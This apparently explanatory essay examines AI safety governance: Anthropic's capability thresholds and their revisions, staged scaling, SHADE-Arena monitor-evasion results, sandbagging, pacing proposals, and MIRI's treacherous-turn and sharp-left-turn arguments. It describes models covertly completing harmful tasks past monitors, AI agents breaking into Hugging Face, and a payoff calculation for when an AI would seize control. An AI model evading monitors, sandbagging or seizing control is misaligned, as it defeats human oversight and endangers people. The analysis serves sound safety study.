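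Even with a clearer definition, whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold was too close to call. In August, Anthropic reported signs that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, gives METR's calculation from the unredacted report, a factor of 1.97, and adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards "not crossed". According to Mowshowitz, METR's estimates ran as high as 3, which makes the uncertainty too wide for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful.

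Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, in an amended prospectus filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Zinner traces how the wording changed. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred. On November 10 it wrote that it had based its determination "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it believed, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

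The two statements are compatible, because the policy lets the company act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. That rule is sensible when evidence arrives late, but outsiders cannot check the company's expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it kept METR from publishing some of the forecasts. Mowshowitz was not persuaded, and thinks Mythos 5.2 itself should have triggered the threshold.

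For a company past this threshold, the policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, tests of the model's tendencies, and public reports with outside review. It calls for a halt only if one of the two competitive situations applies. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

### Should a threshold move?

A threshold does little to limit a developer that can change it whenever a model approaches it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He argues that rules were agreed in advance to bind companies when they are in a hurry to release something and good at finding excuses. He wants companies to honor a threshold even when they think it should not count, and to accept some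 real disadvantage from doing so.

Anthropic's record offers some evidence for his argument. Its first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but in October 2024 the company downgraded that threshold to a checkpoint that only prompted more testing. In February 2026 it removed the entry-level-researcher threshold, two weeks after saying how hard it had become to rule out that a model had crossed it. Williams and Freund point out that crossing the old threshold would have committed Anthropic to an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, and that the company no longer promises one.

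Defenders of the revisions reply that Anthropic wrote the first rules before anyone had seen the models they would cover. It set the self-copying threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more, and later judged that models with that level of ability did not need the stronger safeguards. Keeping a mistaken threshold would have directed effort at the wrong danger. Not every change has loosened the rules. The February 2026 threshold for new biological weapons required damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, and the May revision lowered this to comparable or worse damage. But the same revision narrowed the threshold to models that replace scarce experts, which Mowshowitz worries will leave out other routes to a weapon. He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax a rule, because otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one.

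Strict consequences can also distort the measurement. If crossing a threshold means an expensive halt, a company has a reason not to find that it has crossed. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for version 3.0. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than promises the company would not keep. They note that the old promise had an escape clause in case competitors did not follow, and that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards in place. Mowshowitz says he was wrong to doubt the value of the new risk reports, which have disclosed a lot that the company could have kept quiet.

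The reply works well for changes in how a threshold describes the danger, where Anthropic could point to something it had learned, but less well for the dropped commitment to pause. Anthropic's main reason for dropping it was that the world might end up less safe if Anthropic paused while less careful developers carried on. This may be true, but it is not evidence that the models are less dangerous than the company had thought. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

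Who makes the change also matters. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and its board approves them, whereas an aircraft manufacturer cannot rewrite the airworthiness rules when its wing fails to meet them. Anthropic recommends something closer to the aviation model, in which third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

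## The case for small steps between tested models

To apply a capability threshold, a developer must judge whether a model has reached a fixed level of danger, which can be hard, as Anthropic's trouble with automated research showed. With staged scaling, the developer only has to compare a new model with one it has already tested and used. If the two differ little, most of what people learned about the old model should hold for the new one.

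The strength of this case depends on the size of the step and how fast behavior can change within it. Suppose testers score a dangerous skill from 0 to 100 and expect harm at 60. Suppose they also have good evidence that the score never rises by more than 8 points when effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubles. A fourfold increase is two doublings, so it can add at most 16 points. A developer whose current model scores 40 can take that step, because the next model will score no higher than 56. If the current model scores 50, the step isn't safe, because the next one might score 66.

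This example depends on a maximum of 8 points, and nobody has established such a maximum for language models. An aircraft can pass from stable flight to flutter with a speed increase of only a few knots, and in some experiments abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew. Small steps still help without a known maximum. If a new ability appears unexpectedly, a developer that has scaled up fourfold since its last full test has less to re-examine than one that has scaled up a hundredfold. It also has a recent, well-studied model to go back to.

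### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Until February 2026, Anthropic decided when a model needed full testing based on how far it had advanced beyond the last fully tested model. The May 2025 version of its policy required a comprehensive assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one. A model met that description if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, as measured by automated tests in areas such as coding and science, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and the software around the model had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer could order an assessment sooner.

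The policy defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement in performance that would come from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. A developer that doubled its training compute and adopted a method twice as efficient would therefore have taken a full fourfold step. This measure closes one gap in a compute cap, which doesn't account for better methods. Anthropic had no similar measure for improvements after pre-training, so it used calendar months for those.

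Three fourfold steps multiply to 64, so a hundredfold rise takes three full steps and part of a fourth:

log 100 / log 4 ≈ 3.3.

A developer following the rule would test at 4, 16 and 64 times the starting level before reaching 100 times that level. Anthropic illustrates ordinary progress with a ninefold gain in a year. At that pace, a fourfold step would take seven to eight months and a hundredfold rise a little over two years. If progress were twice as fast, both times would halve.

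The first version of the policy combined the fourfold interval with the sixfold buffer that Anthropic dropped in October 2024. A model that was sixfold short of the dangerous level at one test would still be 1.5-fold short at the next, after growing fourfold. Without the buffer, a model could pass one test and cross the threshold before the next. Anthropic had two partial substitutes for the buffer. Its testers made informal forecasts of how much results would improve before the next round, and if a model was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

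More frequent testing has a drawback too. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval for counting post-training improvements from three months to six, because teams were spending their time repeating evaluations instead of improving them.

The July 2026 version of the policy has no fourfold rule. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones it thinks pose significantly greater risks than those it has covered before. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analyzed. If it judges that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish the analysis within 30 days.

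The policy doesn't define "significantly" numerically, so the only fixed interval left is measured in months, and progress per month varies. At a ninefold gain per year, six months brings a threefold gain. At double that rate, or 81-fold per year, six months brings a ninefold gain, more than twice the old limit. This is a practical concern because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself, which could make the next six months faster still. A separate analysis could catch a large step between reports, but only if Anthropic decides that the step is large.

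### How far the evidence about Claude Opus 4 reached

In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) tried to specify when evidence about one model would stop applying to its successors. It assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would autonomously take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic did this as a rehearsal, since Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold that would have required the assessment. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

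Part of the reasoning was about Opus 4 itself. It made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it showed no consistent dangerous goals, and Anthropic had some monitoring in place. The rest relied on its similarity to the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Researchers inside and outside the company had spent at least several person-years looking for dangerous objectives in Sonnet 3.7, a very large number of people had used it, and its behavior had not changed in any major, safety-relevant way between internal testing and public use. If Anthropic's training tended to produce models that behaved well only during tests, some difference should have appeared after Sonnet 3.7's release. Because Opus 4 was trained similarly, its good behavior in tests was more believable.

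Gradual progress also makes it easier to judge whether a model is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. Opus 4's unreliability was a reason to think it could not carry out a complicated plot, but a capable model might only pretend to be unreliable. Each earlier model had been somewhat more reliable than the last, and Opus 4 fitted the trend. If it was faking its errors, then within about one generation models had gone from being unreliable to being highly reliable and both able and inclined to hide it. Anthropic thought this very unlikely. Without a history of similar models, it would have wanted more evidence from the model's internal computations.

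But even between two similar models, particular results could move in opposite directions. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful task without alerting a monitor while working on an ordinary one. When the models could reason in a hidden scratchpad, Opus 4 succeeded in 26 percent of attempts and Sonnet 3.7 in 16 percent. When the monitor could read their extended reasoning, Opus 4 succeeded in 0 percent and Sonnet 3.7 in 11 percent, because Opus 4 kept mentioning the harmful task there despite clear instructions not to. Sonnet 3.7's results were a fair guide to the general level of success, since both models mostly failed, but a tester could not have used them to predict whether the next model would do better or worse in a given setting.

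Anthropic listed the claims its argument depended on, each with an example of something that would cast doubt on it until someone investigated. The table gives seven of these claims. In reinforcement learning, an episode is one attempt at a task.

| Claim | Example of what would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Progress is gradual | At least 5 times the reinforcement-learning episodes, or pre-training gains equal to a fivefold increase in compute |
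| The model has no new abilities that defeat the alignment audit | Reasoning gains equal to three months or more of early-2025 frontier progress |
| The model reasons mostly in readable text | A new mechanism that moves far more of the reasoning out of text |
| Tests can detect the skills needed for deception | A new method that cuts failures on a sabotage test to less than half of Opus 4's |
| Every widely used model has had an audit | Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model, even inside the company |
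| Many people can see what the model does | A risky setting in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see its behavior |
| People take part in critical safety work | A research function that the model does almost alone, without expert review |

This set of limits is closer to an aircraft's operating envelope than a single number is, because it covers the conditions of use as well as the model. The limits are measured from different starting points, which affects how much change they allow. Anthropic measured the fivefold limit from the previous model that the report covered, so three successive fourfold increases would each stay within it but add up to a 64-fold increase. The limits on reasoning and sabotage skill are measured from Opus 4 itself, so a series of small gains would eventually exceed them.

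Anthropic expected nearly every newly fine-tuned model to need a fresh audit, because a small amount of fine-tuning can change behavior a lot. It exempted only very small "patch" runs on a model it had already evaluated. A patch had to use less than 5 percent of the compute used to fine-tune the model, and Anthropic had to expect no change in the model's alignment. The second requirement matters more, because a run that uses little compute can still have a large effect. But it relies on the developer's expectation about what an audit would check. US aviation guidance is stricter, since a manufacturer needs evidence before it can skip the flutter flight test on a modified airplane.

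For larger changes, Anthropic could repeat part of the audit, as it did for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. The checks included an automated auditor (a model that probes another model's behavior), tests of whether the model would turn against its user's organization, and SHADE-Arena. Anthropic found no major new concern and no gain in sabotage ability. Opus 4.1 also reasoned much like Opus 4, performed about as well as Anthropic expected, and was only moderately better overall. Anthropic therefore counted it as covered. The public cannot check the size of the step because Anthropic redacted some details of the comparison, though it showed them to METR.

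Anthropic excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 because both showed more evaluation awareness, meaning they were better able to tell when they were being tested. It also cited Sonnet 4.5's additional capabilities, but gave no other reason for excluding Haiku 4.5. So a model could fall outside the evidence without any of the increases in training that the table describes, because tests had become a less reliable guide to how it would behave elsewhere.

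Both models were already public when Anthropic finalized the report on October 26, 2025. The conditions stopped the company from overstating what its old evidence showed, but they did not delay the new models' release. A model outside the conditions needed a revised argument, which the company could write after the model went on sale.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

In its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic reported a larger difference in capability between its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the previous one, Claude Opus 4.6, than between earlier releases. It said it was therefore giving less weight to the argument from continuity, which assumes that progress is gradual.

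Anthropic still held to the argument. It reasoned that earlier models could not have reliably hidden dangerous goals across so much use, so somebody would have noticed signs of any they had. Nobody did, which suggests that the company's way of making models doesn't tend to produce such goals. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was still developed like its predecessors in the ways that matter most for alignment.

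That argument is about how Anthropic makes its models, and it is weaker than the one for Opus 4, which also relied on that model's limited abilities. Mythos Preview could do many tasks that take a human specialist hours or days. It was also better at getting around restrictions, and Anthropic used it heavily inside the company, where it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions under review. Anthropic had also found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment, but it ran those experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and said the gap in capability significantly limited its confidence that the result would hold for Mythos Preview.

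Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models. It gave access to only a limited group of customers. It also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not consider these errors dangerous at this level of capability, but they would be unacceptable for a more capable model.

The fourfold rule had lapsed six weeks earlier, but even in force it would not have prevented the jump, because it governed when Anthropic had to test, not how far it could train. AI developers also have less direct control over the size of each step than flight testers do. The X-59 team chose a speed for each flight, and the aircraft flew at about that speed. An AI developer can't set a model's capability directly, so it chooses the compute, data and methods and then measures how much capability has increased. It can also check partly trained versions along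 the way.

### A stricter comparison in the EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also lets them reuse evidence from earlier models. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable, if three conditions hold. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in design, behavior, tools or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. It can then skip some of the usual work, including assessment by independent outside evaluators.

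Anthropic's fivefold limit let the company apply evidence from tested models to models somewhat beyond them. The EU test mostly limits developers to applying such evidence within the range of capability they have already examined. A cheaper or smaller version of an existing model could pass the EU test. Opus 4.1, a moderate improvement on Opus 4, might not have passed, and Mythos Preview clearly would not have passed when compared with Opus 4.6.

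The stricter test gives a firmer bound but covers fewer models. It will rarely apply at the frontier, where each release is meant to outperform the last. It also still depends on what the developer knows, so a model would pass if its benchmark scores were unchanged and it had a new tendency that nobody had noticed.

### Slowing the steps down

Developers can take small steps so quickly that nobody has time to study the results of one before the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress for two reasons. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar tendencies could take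 over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can act, deceive and hack, so researchers have something relevant to study. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then agreements with other governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, bringing in outside evaluators.

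In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, Amodei went further and proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI's contribution to its own development. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He also said that Anthropic would try a 14-day version by itself, in a passage quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

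Anthropic had also delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks or more, moving the start from November to January. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft, and no incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

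Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI might speed up its own development, expect much less from the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks mainly because Anthropic's other research continues while the large training run waits.

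In the same group's model, waiting periods have a larger effect if a company applies them to every new AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
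|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

The later milestones are delayed more because more models have had to wait by then. The total delay is still modest because a company goes on doing research with its previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström's rougher calculation shows how much this research matters. He assumed six more generations of models, with no progress during each 14-day wait, and got 84 days. This is more than twice the 37 days that Gould and Bostock found, although the two calculations have slightly different end points.

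All the figures in the table are uncertain, and they come from one model of AI progress, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Since 126 days is about a third of a year, the figures would have to be wrong by a large factor for a 60-day wait to add the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

The AI Futures Project had already proposed stronger measures. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the US government:

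- *A temporary pause* on improving frontier models, including internal ones, until other measures are ready.
- *Limits on how companies use their computers*, for example at least 70 percent for serving outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results they publish. This would leave 5 percent for everything else, including secret work on more capable models.
- *A limit on the models that do AI research.* Companies could use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
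- *A maximum level of risk*, which independent assessors would estimate. The example they give is a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month.

Lifland and colleagues regard the last option as the best in principle but the hardest to carry out, because risk estimates are subjective. Even the limit they give as an example, a 1 percent risk every month, is high, because it adds up to about 11 percent in a year.

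Häggström objects to slowing down instead of stopping. In Häggström's comparison, someone driving through thick fog near a cliff should stop the car, but Amodei has offered to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Lifland would also prefer a pause, during which the United States would try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and expects that it would take many years to make the risk very small. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

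They disagree mostly about how much safety research could achieve in a year or two. If it could solve most of the problem in that time, a modest slowdown in the United States might be enough. If the work needs a decade, the American lead over China is too short, and only an international agreement would help.

### Does more time make the steps smaller?

The step from one tested model to the next is roughly the rate of progress multiplied by the time between them, so a delay makes the step larger unless it also slows research. In Anthropic's illustration of ordinary progress, better methods alone triple the effective compute of a run of a given size each year, and so raise it by about 14 percent in six weeks. The model that Anthropic starts training in January could therefore be slightly further from the last tested one than a model started in November would have been.

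A delay can still be useful. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects including alignment. That may slow progress as well as improve safety. More study of existing models also gives developers better evidence for predicting how the next one will behave, though it doesn't narrow the gap between them.

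A 14-day wait leaves little room for such study. METR's confidence that Claude Opus 4.6 had not automated dangerous research rested partly on months of public use. The nine-month rule would allow time for such evidence. At Anthropic's illustrative pace, it would also put the models doing research about a factor of five behind the frontier in effective compute. The rule would keep the newest model from helping to build its successors, where a hidden fault could spread, until people had seen much more of how it behaves, though it would not make that model any more predictable.

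A developer can make the steps smaller only by training less ambitious models or by using test results to decide when to continue. Anthropic has moved slightly towards the second. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The X-59 team also reviewed its results before flying faster, but it could check them against predicted loads and stability margins. Anthropic will have to judge for itself whether its progress is satisfactory.

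## The case that no such limit bounds behavior

Compute limits, capability thresholds and staged scaling all depend on judging later models by experience with tested ones. Some researchers, several of them at MIRI, deny that this can work for an AI capable of overpowering the people in charge of it. Their arguments challenge two things that an operating envelope needs, though they are mostly not about operating envelopes as such.

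One assumption behind such limits is that behavior changes smoothly. Suppose an AI pursues some goal, and cooperating with its developers is worth 10 points towards that goal. Seizing control is worth 100 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The AI does better by cooperating if its chance of success is below 10 percent, and by seizing control if the chance is higher. A rise from 9 to 11 percent would therefore switch it from cooperating to seizing control, though its training compute and test scores might hardly have changed. Flutter in an aircraft's wings also starts abruptly, but it depends on physical quantities that engineers can measure, such as airspeed. The AI's switch depends on its goal and on the options it can find, which neither compute nor benchmarks measure.

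The other is safe testing. A test pilot can approach a limit and turn back, but nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to defeat its overseers to see what it would do.

The example assumes an AI that searches for the best way to reach a fixed goal. Today's language models may not work like that, and Anthropic found no consistent dangerous goals in Claude Opus 4. The skeptics are concerned about more capable systems, and they give three reasons why good behavior now might not last.

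### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the treacherous turn in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage also available online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines years in which driverless cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in an isolated environment, or sandbox. Its behavior keeps improving as they increase its intelligence, and they let it out.

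A treacherous turn happens when an AI cooperates while it is weak, then acts on its own values once it is strong enough to succeed. The AI may have planned this from the start. It may also accept being shut down, or malfunction in a reassuring way, if it expects the engineers to build a successor with similar goals and to trust that successor more. This possibility is a problem for staged scaling, which relies on what people learned from the previous model.

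The turn can also happen without deceit. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time, the only way to do this is to be helpful and earn money. Then the AI becomes clever enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. A test for hidden intentions before then would have found nothing, because the AI had none.

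Bostrom's story makes some encouraging results hard to interpret, such as GPT-6 Astra behaving better than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulated hacking test. Either better training or the early part of a treacherous turn would produce that improvement. The result counts against the idea that Astra attacks whenever it can, but it doesn't show what a stronger successor would do with a better opportunity.

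### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in 2022 that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means making an AI's goals and behavior what its developers intend. A try is critical when the system is capable enough that a failure would kill everyone, so no one could learn from the failure as engineers normally do.

A weaker system does not have the same options as a stronger one, however much developers test it. Yudkowsky and Soares, in a passage quoted in the discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), distinguish the conditions before an AI could kill everyone from the conditions after. They compare testing in the earlier conditions to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to see whether he could be trusted with a country. The townspeople can still throw him out, so neither he nor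 they learn much about how he would act with real power.

Developers could try to fool an AI into believing it had a real chance. They would then need a theory of how its thinking in the simulation relates to its thinking in the real situation, and they could not fully test that theory either.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, introduced the "sharp left turn" in a 2022 essay. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work well in areas far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its alignment will not carry over to those areas. In his summary, capabilities generalize further than alignment.

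His example is a fictional company called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games to follow goals stated in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and to avoid stripping the landscape of resources. The company also finds that the systems answer moral questions well. After the turn, the systems can still use what they learned about estimating probabilities, because accurate estimates are useful everywhere, but they are no longer willing to be shut down, because that would get in the way of almost any goal.

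According to Soares, many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. An AI that misjudges the world fails at all sorts of tasks, so training keeps improving its judgment. No equally strong force pushes it towards its developers' goals, since accurate thinking can serve any goal. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than a desire for descendants, and they invented condoms once they could reason about reproduction.

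Soares does not mean that the AI must redesign itself. Humans overtook chimpanzees without knowing how to improve their own brains.

| Argument | What changes | Must the AI have hidden anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Treacherous turn | The AI becomes strong enough for a different plan to work best | Sometimes |
| First critical try | A failure becomes impossible to recover from | No |
| Sharp left turn | Abilities spread to new areas and alignment does not | No |

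### What survives gradual progress

Soares's argument depends most on speed, because he expects alignment to fail at the same time as capabilities suddenly improve. If capabilities spread to one new area at a time, over several generations of models, developers could see alignment fail in one area and respond before the next, even if capabilities still generalized further than alignment.

The first-critical-try argument does not depend on a sudden jump in capability. However slowly AI improves, some model will be the first that could win against humanity, and no earlier model will have had quite the same opportunity. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their concerns do not depend on whether progress is fast or slow. They say their best guess is that machine intelligence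 has thresholds.

Steady progress can also make danger rise quickly. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* compares an AI's ability to outwit humanity to a chess player's Elo rating. In the standard Elo formula, a player's expected score against an opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Ignoring draws, this is the chance of winning.

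| Rating difference | −800 | −400 | −200 | 0 | +200 | +400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 1% | 9% | 24% | 50% | 76% | 91% |

A chess player who starts 800 rating points behind and gains 400 adds 8 percentage points to the chance of winning. The next 400 points add 41 percentage points. The post notes that the abilities needed to outwit humanity might not all emerge at once or in the same model, which would give researchers time to study them separately. The chance of winning rises smoothly, so a developer who knew where its model stood on the curve could stop well before the steep part. But chess ratings come from thousands of games, and humanity has no comparable rating that a developer could use to place its model on the curve.

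Gradual progress makes a treacherous turn easier to catch if the AI acts before it is likely to succeed. With the payoffs in the earlier example, the AI would act as soon as its chance of success passed 10 percent, and about nine times in ten the developers would survive and be warned. If cooperating were worth 90 points instead of 10, the AI would wait for a 90 percent chance. So a turn without warning requires an AI that loses little by waiting. An AI that expected its developers to retrain it soon, or a rival to act first, would have a reason to try early.

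### Warning signs at lower stakes

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the main reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn something from earlier experiments and failures.

Christiano argues partly from how developers train AI. They keep training a system as its intelligence grows, so at each stage alignment has to carry over only to a slightly more intelligent system, rather than from a weak system to a vastly more intelligent one. They also reward impressive results, which works against any system that conceals its abilities. He therefore expects that before any AI can do something decisive, others will have done something slightly less impressive.

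He also thinks evolution is a poor analogy, because no one was using natural selection to make humans want descendants, and that animal breeding is a closer one. If the smartest of the friendly humans had carefully bred people for friendliness, he thinks the breeding could plausibly have kept working until well beyond present human abilities. This supports a more hopeful guess than Soares's, but it is still only an analogy, and an animal that behaves well only when watched can fool a breeder.

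In a 2018 essay that Yudkowsky went through passage by passage in 2021, Christiano wrote that the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligence arrives. He expects AI to transform the world noticeably before then. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says he defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards. Christiano still put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

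Josh Clymer challenges Soares's claim about generalization more directly in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025). Researchers have trained models to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, and found that the models also follow instructions in other languages and in programming. Clymer concludes that early AI systems able to compete with people might keep following instructions even with much broader powers than they had in training.

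This is evidence that at least one desirable habit generalizes, but it doesn't show that the habit would survive when disobedience could succeed. Soares had already said that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, since he expects AI to improve on such measures before the turn. He admits that skeptics of his view will therefore probably stay skeptical until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass some important level of capability without a turn. He does not specify the level, so his prediction is hard to test before the turn happens. Yudkowsky and Soares count cheating and deception by current models as warning signs, and it's hard to see why good behavior should then be almost worthless as evidence.

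The stronger reply in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) is that people may get warnings and fail to use them. Early failures may look minor, it argues, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. It also contrasts AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, including damaged wiring and a cabin full of pure oxygen. An AI company usually retrains a misbehaving model until the behavior becomes rare, without learning exactly what caused it.

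*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* uses the Titan submersible as an example of measurement without understanding. In its account, the operator, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fiber hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The hull survived a few more deep dives, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. OceanGate had measurements, but no reliable theory of which readings meant that the hull was about to fail.

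Events in 2026 gave some support to each side. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems long before any AI could defeat humanity, the kind of lower-stakes failure that Christiano expected. Yudkowsky and Soares had called the response to earlier signs a "collective shrug", but OpenAI paused some training and Amodei called for slower progress, which is more than the two might have predicted. But a pause is useful only if developers learn what went wrong, and they cannot tell from a lower rate of attacks in a simulation alone whether they have removed the cause or only made it harder to see.

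Jakub Kraus reviewed the book for Lawfare in December 2025 and judged its central thesis unproven. He identified open questions, including what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Gradual progress makes useful warnings more likely, but it can't guarantee that the last warning will come before the first critical try.

### A cap far below the danger

Most of this argument doesn't apply if the compute cap is low enough. An AI that never becomes strong enough to defeat its overseers cannot succeed at a treacherous turn, and its developers never face a critical try. A regulator who keeps everyone far below that level doesn't need to know how AI behaves near it.

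Yudkowsky and Soares themselves favor this approach. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, they want an international authority to monitor every cluster larger than eight of the best chips of 2024, and they want to ban publishing research into more efficient AI. Their objection therefore applies to limits that let development continue towards the dangerous level, with tests to show when to stop, but not to a limit that stops development early.

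The low cap still has the weaknesses of the MIRI draft, because methods improve and nobody knows where the critical level is. It would also rule out only disasters that require great capability. A permitted model could still give bad advice, help a criminal or damage a company's computers.

### What the skeptics would accept

The skeptics would accept less than certainty. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mathematical proof of good behavior is probably impossible, because its assumptions about the real world could be wrong. Soares follows Yudkowsky in calling an AI safe if it has less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures is far stricter. They think we lack a good reason to believe that an AI meets even their very low standard.

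A mature science of how AI systems think would provide a good reason to trust such a limit. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a field whose experts could predict what would change as an AI became a little smarter, and test rival theories against data. They would know which parts of the AI's thinking to monitor and what each signal meant. Aircraft engineers have something close to this for untested combinations of speed and load.

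Even a good theory would have to work on the first critical try. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that theoretical and experimental plans share this weakness, since researchers must develop both without the most important feedback and hope they generalize. A theory would deserve more trust if it had correctly predicted how several new models would differ from earlier ones. Developers could build that track record only by developing models in steps and writing down their predictions in advance, so meeting the skeptics' standard for a real bound depends partly on the gradual progress Christiano expects.

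## Whether capabilities appear suddenly as models grow

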